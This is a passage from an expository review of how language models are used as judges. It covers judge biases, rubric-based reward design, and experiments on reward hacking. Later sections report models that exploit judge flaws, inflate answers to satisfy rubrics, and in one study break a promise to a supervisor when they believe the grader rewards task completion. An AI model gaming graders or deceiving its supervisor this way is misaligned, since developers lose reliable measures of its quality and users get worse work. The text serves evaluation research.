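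Correcting for chance agreement can change which judge looks best. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with experts at nearly the same rate (75.3% and 73.9%), but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. However, this test had only 100 samples, and the kappa for the three judges' majority vote had a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. A department that checks a hundred essays can rule out a terrible judge but can't tell which of two decent ones is better. Soumik's 400 pairs gave a margin of error of about five percentage points on raw agreement.

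When nearly every revision is an improvement, chance agreement is so high that a few mistakes can give a good judge a low kappa, so it makes sense to publish the full table of who chose what. Kappa also doesn't show where the errors fall, and they might all involve students writing in a second language. For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation instead, but it would be perfect even if the judge gave every essay two points more than the teachers did.

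### A test of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest test of model judges so far, with about 541,000 judgments collected from 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, labeled with human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items for which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

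Chance explains only part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about a third, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie. Agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.5 would correspond to agreement on about two-thirds of all pairs. Soumik found similar agreement, between 58% and 71%, on a sample of the same benchmark with ties included. The familiar claim that judges agree with people more than 80% of the time therefore depends partly on leaving out the pairs that people called ties.

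Judges' rankings shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, all the kappas lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences changed a judge's rank a lot. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so judges that are about equally good at predicting preferences can differ greatly at recognizing correct answers. A department that picks its judge from a public leaderboard may learn very little about how the judge will handle history essays.

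Norman and colleagues also ran judges repeatedly on the same items. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. Repeatability alone doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always chose the first essay would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa, test every pair in both orders, run the judge at least three times and use at least two different benchmarks. They switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning and used one prompt, so the same judges might do better in other conditions.

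### Position bias

One test for position bias is to show the judge the same pair of essays twice, with the order reversed the second time, and check whether it prefers a different essay. Another is to show it two identical essays, where any preference must come from position.

This bias has shrunk a lot in the best models. Norman and colleagues report that earlier studies found flips in 25% to 50% of pairs. In their own tests, the median judge flipped on 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on less than 4% of pairs on both. Soumik gave judges identical answers and measured a bias of at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first.

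Other results from 2026 are much worse. The four older model families that Awuni and colleagues studied flipped on 55.4% of pairs. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four language models comparing dictionary definitions chose the first one 65.7% of the time.

The same model can also look fair in one test and biased in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned only slightly towards one position in Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and in 87% of these it chose whichever summary came second. Of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, only GPT-5.4 had no measurable leaning, yet it was among the more biased judges on MT-Bench.

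Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 150,000 evaluations for an earlier paper titled *Judging the Judges*. They found that position bias depends strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers and only weakly on their length. The order of the answers can affect the judgment most when they are about equally good, and such close comparisons also decide who gets the last of fifty scholarships.

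### Length and style

Length bias is harder to test, because longer essays are often better. To separate length from quality, Soumik had a model pad answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the shorter answer) to 1 (always choosing the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answers slightly more often, but its score of −0.12 could easily be noise, since there were only 50 pairs. When the shorter answer was worse because it had been truncated, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

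Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges. For every judge, the correlation between its verdict and the difference in length between two answers was less than 0.011. They take this as evidence that the problem has faded since 2023. It may have, but their method does not hold quality fixed, and some of the same models preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found length bias in three of four judges, and warns that choosing a judge by accuracy alone can hide differences in bias between judges.

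Style bias was the largest bias Soumik measured. The test gave judges the same content twice, once as plain prose and once with the markdown headings, bullet points and bold type that chatbots often use. On the same scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown was 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4's 0.68 and Llama's 0.40. Only GPT-4o was nearly neutral, at 0.10. People might also find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik asked two annotators to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

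Two annotators are very few, but the gap is wide. Without comparable older measurements, it is unclear whether this bias has shrunk. A history department can easily remove the markdown before judging, but a confident tone or fashionable vocabulary, which Soumik did not test, is harder to remove.

### Self-preference

Piaget and colleagues found self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points among their dictionary judges, but the models may have preferred their own definitions partly because those definitions were better. Researchers have found several ways to separate bias from differences in quality.

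One way to check whether a model overrates its own answers is to ask uninvolved judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with outside "gold" judgments, and concluded that one large model's high opinion of its answers was probably deserved. It also found less bias in larger models, but later studies have not confirmed this pattern.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used only pairs of answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, out of ten. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%,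 so its bias was about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against 42.2%, a bias of −23 points. Of the 20 models, eight favored themselves, nine favored others and three showed no clear bias. The method assumes that the two outside models can recognize equal quality. Human experts sorted deliberately difficult pairs the same way about 80% of the time.

Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers to test whether judges favor models from their own family. All four families' answers got more support from their own family's judge than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points, and the difference for Yi was the same. A simple count would have made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge look fair, because Qwen's answers were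 the best in the study and Yi's were the weakest. Much of the preference may come from familiarity, since the estimated effect fell by 61% once the analysis accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of judges' apparent preference for their own answers is bias. A judge that got a mathematics problem wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, so it might vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. The study therefore compared how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the excess votes for its own as bias. Across 37,448 evaluations, about 10% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained. The remaining bias was uneven, and Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own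 wrong answers by 19 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The early studies therefore overestimated self-preference. It matters most to the history department if some students write with the same model that marks their work. Using a judge from another model family is a simple precaution, though that family will have biases too.

### What the corrections cost

The standard remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ, which doubles the number of runs. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. But it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, because a tie was always wrong there. Randomizing the order requires no extra runs and is enough if only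 averages over many essays matter, but it does not protect an individual student whose essay happened to come second. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to predict flips from a model's internal activity during a single run, which would make the second run unnecessary but requires access to the model's internals.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and reduced its style bias from 0.68 to 0.49. The only added expense is the longer output. However, Roytburg and colleagues and Yang, Hu and colleagues both found that it doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. The second group had more success when they made the judge choose between two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, then took the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly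 biased models, but each verdict cost more.

Soumik's best configuration on MT-Bench combined reasoning and a rubric, and judged each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reached 71.0% agreement at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about 1.5 cents. At those prices, comparing every pair among 2,000 scholarship essays would cost about $2,000 with Gemini or $30,000 with Claude, and more in practice because essays are longer than chatbot answers. The same configuration reduced Llama's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%, so the department would have to test any correction on its own essays first.

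That test is likely to be the expensive part. If two teachers each spent 15 minutes on 400 essays, they would need 200 hours.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Disagreement among experts limits how closely a judge can match them. In PRBench, two experts who applied the same criteria to the same answers had a kappa of only 0.589, and two of the three judges tested had kappas of about 0.60 with the experts. But in ResearchRubrics, the judges remained at least 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement.

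But a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If two teachers each sort essays into pass and fail correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on 81% of essays and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge that agrees with teachers as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as good as one more teacher, and may still have room to improve. The average of several teachers' verdicts would be a better standard for the judge.

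This reasoning assumes that every essay has a correct mark. But suppose half of the department's historians consistently prefer the original but careless essay about a strike, and half prefer the careful but unoriginal one. No single verdict can agree with more than half of them. Asking more historians would not help, because they disagree about what a history essay should do. Training them until they all gave the same answer would also be a mistake, since a practice revises its standards partly through arguments like this.

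Model judges seem to miss this kind of disagreement. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five models and three people rate the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective criteria it was only 58% and 66% as high, although the models agreed well with one another. Agreement among five model judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a question that divides historians.

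The department can find out which kind of disagreement it has by giving teachers some of the same essays again a few weeks later, without their earlier marks. A teacher who reverses her own verdict was probably unsure or tired. If two teachers repeat their opposite verdicts and can both explain why, they hold different standards. The department could then check the judge against each group of teachers separately, and have it report when an essay would please one group but not the other.

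## Testing the judge by training against it

A judge can agree with teachers about nearly every essay in a test and still fail once somebody optimizes for its scores. The test consists of ordinary essays, but optimization selects essays the judge scores highly, so it favors those the judge overrates. Researchers can find out how much this matters by optimizing against the judge, then asking better judges whether the essays have improved.

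### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing for a measure can go wrong. In the regressional variant, the measure contains random error, so the essay with the highest score is usually lucky as well as good. In the extremal variant, the relation between the measure and quality breaks down outside the range where anyone checked it. Essays with fifteen sources may be better than essays with five, but an essay with two hundred is probably worse. In the causal variant, the measure correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Good historians may mention archives more often than bad ones, but a student doesn't improve an essay by inserting the word "archive". In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals manipulates the measure, for example by rewriting a scientific paper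 to please AI reviewers.

The regressional variant is easy to calculate. Let a draft's score be S = Q + E, where Q is its quality and E is an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 drafts scores on average 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score, and the winning draft's quality is only 1.77 above the mean, compared with 2.51 with a perfect judge.

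This is disappointing, but the user still gets a much better draft than a random one. With errors of this kind, picking from more drafts always helps, and picking from 10,000 would raise the quality of the chosen draft to 2.72.

Quality falls only if the judge makes a rarer and larger kind of mistake. Suppose that one draft in a thousand also contains a phrase that adds 6 points to its score without improving its quality. When the judge picks from 100 drafts, the winner scores about 3.8 and its quality is about 1.6 above average. When it picks from 1,000, the winner's score rises to about 5.8, but its quality falls to about 1.2 above average, because a draft with the phrase now wins more than half the time. A department that checked this judge on 400 ordinary essays would have a 67% chance of never seeing the phrase.

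Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such a rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They studied reward models, an earlier kind of automated judge that scores answers without giving reasons. They used a large reward model in place of human opinion and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the large model's score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers differ from the original model's usual ones. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

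A history department could run a small test of this kind without training anything. A language model would write 100 drafts for each of 30 assignments, and the judge would pick its favorite from each batch. A teacher would then compare the favorite with a randomly chosen draft, without knowing which was which. Reading all 60 essays would take 15 hours at 15 minutes each. If a trick that fools the judge appears in 1% of drafts, it has a 63% chance of turning up in each batch of 100, so the department would probably catch it. The chance falls to 1% for a trick that appears in 0.01% of drafts, though reinforcement learning could still make that trick common.

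### Turning a rubric into a reward

Researchers who test judges by training against them have mostly used rubrics, because a rubric shows which points the judge credited wrongly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each answer the reward

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|.

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Σ₊ sums over the criteria for desirable features, which have positive weights, and Σ₋ sums over the criteria for undesirable features, which have negative weights. An answer gains reward for each desirable feature it has and each undesirable one it lacks, and the total lies between 0 and 1.

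They compute this reward twice. The training judge's verdicts give the proxy reward, and the verdicts of a reference panel of three stronger models give the reference reward. Every 25 rounds of training, they also ask how much of the model's newest credit is undeserved:

exploitation rate = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ.

Nₖ is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion that it did not credit at the previous check, and Jₖ is 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion.

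For example, a rubric for an essay about a failed strike might have four criteria, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1. At one check, the judge credits only the criterion weighted 4, so the proxy reward is 0.4. At the next check, it credits all four, and the proxy reward rises to 1.0. The whole panel rejects the criterion weighted 3 but accepts the rest, so the reference reward is 0.7. The new credits have a total weight of 6, of which 3 is undeserved, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The model has improved by half as much as its proxy reward has risen.

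### Weak and strong training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions in medicine and in science. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge agreed with the majority of a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science. The stronger judge agreed with the majority on about 92% in both fields.

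Under the weak judge, the proxy reward rose sharply, while the reference reward rose much less and then leveled off. The exploitation rate, the share of new credit that was undeserved, climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For two larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine also climbed about 25 points under the weak judge, so the problem is not limited to small models.

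None of these rates starts near zero, so part of each reflects ordinary misjudgment rather than anything the model learned. The rise under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the rates themselves. Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations, support this interpretation. The model trained under the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 rounds, then lost about a fifth of that gain by round 450. The model trained under the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

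In training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the stronger one, a gap that would have been hard to predict from a conventional test. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field on answers by GPT-4 models. On a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight, the weak judge scored 76.3 out of 100 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the stronger judge and the panel's members scored about 80 in both. A department that saw only these figures might well choose the weak judge because it is cheaper.

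A department comparing judges should look separately at how often each one wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects criteria, because the direction of a judge's errors is more informative than their total. When a judge wrongly accepts a criterion, training reinforces whatever earned the credit. A wrong rejection takes some credit away from the model but doesn't reinforce what it did. On ordinary science answers, the weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, while the stronger judge wrongly accepted 5.5%.

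Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause, and three kinds of error each accounted for about a third of them:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for part of a requirement. If the strike essay had to explain both why the workers walked out and why they went back, such a judge would pass an essay that explained only the walkout.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. An essay might call the union's newspaper unreliable without giving a reason, and the judge would supply the reason itself.
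- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something related to the requirement but not the same, such as a general remark about wages where the rubric asked for a particular pay cut.

The mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that a better judge makes these errors less often, but that the errors it still makes are no safer. It also suggests splitting every compound criterion into parts as an easy precaution, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

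### Knowing when to stop

Under the weak judge, the proxy reward kept rising until about the end of training, so it did not show that the model had stopped improving. The reference panel showed this, but it required three calls to expensive models for every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the "self-internalization gap", which requires no judge.

To compute it, they put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then measure how likely the model would be to write those same answers with the rubric and without it. The gap is the average of

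log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric),

divided by the length of the answer. It is normally negative, because the model is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.7 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.2. As the gap approaches zero, the model is coming to write by default as it would with the rubric in front of it.

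In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 rounds of the reward's peak. In medicine under the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best reference reward, while training to the end would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The difference is small, although the HealthBench results suggest that the reference reward understates the damage.

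A more serious limitation is that the signal measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is bad. Under the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, though by then the answers had become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the answers were better overall by having the same panel compare medical answers from the trained and untrained models, with and without the rubric. They used the model trained under the stronger judge, so crude judging errors were not the main problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

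The ratings without the rubric explain why. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell by about one point. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Rubric writers can list what an answer should include much more easily than every way it might go wrong. In a sample of 12,956 rubric items, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a symptom, a disclaimer or a clear style. Only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. For the strike essay, a teacher can list the union, the employer, the newspaper and the pay cut, but not every false statement a student might make about them. Under such a rubric, adding a paragraph may earn credit and almost never loses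 any.

The model's behavior fits this explanation. The share of inclusion criteria that its answers met, weighted by importance, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and for safety disclaimers alone it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share for correctness and omission criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. But this is only a correlation, because nobody trained a second model on a better balanced rubric to see whether the quality of its answers would still decline. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on its prompts. However, the model had trained on the original rubrics in both cases, so this result doesn't show whether training on a better balanced rubric would help.

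This evaluation again relied on a panel of model judges, and their prompt included something like a rubric. They had to rate five qualities, including conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Most doctors would probably agree with that last rule, but the prompt describes the trained model's faults so closely that judges with a simpler prompt might have preferred the untrained model less often, especially since many model judges favor long, heavily formatted answers. A few dozen comparisons by doctors would have been more useful than another model on the panel.

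A stronger judge reduced this failure but didn't eliminate it. One panel member's ratings of overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the stronger one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science under the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model from before training.

### Repairing the rubric before training

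If rubrics fail because they leave things out, developers can look for the omissions before a model exploits them. They can draw criteria from experts' own prose, and institutions can update a rubric during use. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes an adversarial approach instead. An attacker model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model checks that the defect is real and serious, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit, and a fourth checks that the revision has not damaged the rest of the rubric. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

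In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only whether the answer is Paris. The attacker answers that it is Paris, in Asia, and gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which people or objective checks had already established the better one. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time on average. The repaired rubrics reached 77.1%, which is 3.12 points above the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an actual bad answer. Repair hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the gain did not come from adding criteria.

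Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used their rubrics to train three small models. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the smallest model, the length-adjusted win rate on one chatbot benchmark rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, against 22.8% with the best rival's rubrics. This is useful but only indirect evidence about reward hacking. They report how good the models were after training, but not whether a stronger judge's score peaked and fell during training, and GPT-4.1 did the grading. The attacker also searches for a few rounds per question, whereas a model in training makes many thousands of attempts.

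A department could do something similar by hand. A teacher who spends an hour trying to write a terrible essay that gets full marks will learn a lot about the rubric.

### Hiding part of the rubric during training

Another approach is to keep each rubric unchanged but score with only some of its criteria at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% each time. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the judge scores them all on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. Tests always use the full rubric.

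In the strike example, the model had learned to get undeserved credit on the criterion weighted 3. In a round without that criterion, an answer that meets the other three gets 7/7 whether or not it uses the trick. An answer that is better in many ways still scores higher in almost every round.

Yang, Guo and colleagues first trained the model without dropout, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked its progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. On difficult medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak of 67.5%. If Claude were only harsher by a constant amount, its scores would have kept rising along with the training judge's.

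Dropping about half the criteria reduced the decline for the largest model tested. Over steps 400 to 600, Claude's average score was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without in medicine, and 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without in science. Gains for smaller models were mostly positive but uneven, and dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still, perhaps because it concentrated the pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

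Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, however. The best score in science was 69.8% with dropout and 67.5% without, and both were far above the late averages. A developer who can consult a stronger judge now and then would therefore gain more from stopping at the peak than from dropout. Dropout is most useful to someone who doesn't know where the peak is, and it adds almost no computation.

It is not clear why dropout works. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that dropping criteria leaves the expected direction of training essentially unchanged, since a trick that goes unrewarded half the time is still rewarded on average. But the reward for a trick tied to one criterion becomes noisier, which may slow the trick's spread. They call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal,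 both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved Claude's scores further in both fields.

### Which flaws a model finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding biases deliberately. In their test environment, CHERRL, an ordinary judge scores each answer, and a second judge adds 0.5 whenever it detects a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, explicit self-praise or a rigid format. For comparison, they counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success at the task.

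They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias, once on following instructions and once on answering health questions. Exploitation began when the bonus had visibly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers, which happened in six of the eight runs. The model never learned to add blessings when following instructions, or to use the rigid format for health questions, perhaps because it almost never did either by chance.

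Wang and colleagues explain the timing with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The ratio divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
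|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Rigid format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

When training makes good answers more common, the features that accompany them become more common too, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. Self-praise mostly appeared in worse answers, so the reward for good work discouraged it at first. There were only six runs, and even the highest ratios were barely above 1. The table therefore supports the claim that models take longer to exploit features of bad answers, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they exploit features of good answers quickly.

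This makes a judge harder to test, because the biases that a model exploits first are likely to be the hardest to notice. A history teacher would spot an essay that praised its own quality, but might not notice the phrase "contested memory" appearing more often, because good essays use it too.

Once exploitation began, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, the model produced the words, the blessing and the self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the rigid format only 66% of the time. The format spread much more slowly, and increasing the bonus did not change this.

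The damage was sometimes large. A model trained on health questions without a planted bias scored 47.4 on HealthBench, while the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a model judge, some of the damaged models looked no worse than before. The instruction-following model that praised itself even scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded the same tricks.

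They also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the start of exploitation. It had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and scores but not the planted bonus. It found exploitation in all six runs, within 16 steps of the reference point in five of them and 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that read each step on its own missed exploitation in three of the six runs, probably because a blessing looks harmless unless the monitor can see that every answer has started to include one. Each run had only one planted bias, though, and several small biases together might be much harder to detect.

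### Models that work out what the grader wants

In CHERRL, the model came across each trick by chance and training then reinforced it. A more capable model might instead try to predict what the grader is likely to reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. The same model might cheat if it expected the grader to miss it.

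If the grader rewards good work, behavior alone cannot distinguish such a model from one that aims to do the task well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

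The models came from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a separate experiment, an open model trained to hack its rewards was also far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, with an average shift of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

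These tests show that a model's beliefs about the grader caused its behavior, which its written reasoning alone could not establish. It is unclear how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The effect also may not extend to essays, since the tests involved coding and honesty.

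If the result does carry over, it weakens two of the safeguards that work against blind trial and error. The first is that a model seldom produces a rare trick by chance, but it could guess that judges like confident prose and try it at once. The second is a reference panel, which would be less reliable because a model that writes for graders in general may please the panel for the same bad reasons it pleases the training judge.

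Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a model trains for 10,000 rounds on history essays alone, a trick that works only on history essays could earn a reward in every round. If the same rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of writing, that trick can earn a reward in only 100 of them, but reward-seeking, which here means working out what the grader rewards, can earn one in all 10,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the training is diverse enough.

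If this hypothesis is right, developers are in an awkward position, because varied training is also the obvious way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. The more kinds of work a judge scores, the more reason developers have to check the model on work it doesn't expect anyone to grade.

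## Judging writing: essays, stories and academic prose

Computers were grading student essays decades before language models existed. In 1966 Ellis Page, an educational psychologist, described a program called Project Essay Grade. Page wanted to measure qualities such as fluency and diction, but computers of the time could measure only features that tended to accompany them, such as the length of the essay and the number of commas, prepositions and uncommon words. He used regression to find the weighted sum of these features that best predicted teachers' marks on a sample of essays. On new essays, the program agreed with a teacher about as well as teachers agreed with one another.

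In 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) began using its program e-rater alongside a human reader to score essays on the GMAT, a business-school admission test. The program looked for grammatical errors and for parts of an argument, such as a thesis and supporting points, but much of its scoring still relied on counts. The 2006 version assessed how well an essay developed its ideas by the average number of words in each part. When ETS invited people to try to fool an early version, one writer repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times and got the top score.

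Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, automated this kind of trick in 2014 with students from MIT and Harvard. Their program, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), took up to three keywords and produced grammatical but meaningless prose full of long, rare words. A commercial grading program gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6, and e-rater gave other BABEL essays high scores. This is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because rare words often appear in good writing but don't make it good. ETS later built a filter to recognize BABEL's output, but the filter didn't change the underlying measure.

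### Grading students' essays

A capable language model can notice that a BABEL essay means nothing, and it can check whether a quotation supports the claim next to it. Its marks may still differ a lot from a teacher's. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 22 models an official scoring rubric and essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scores:

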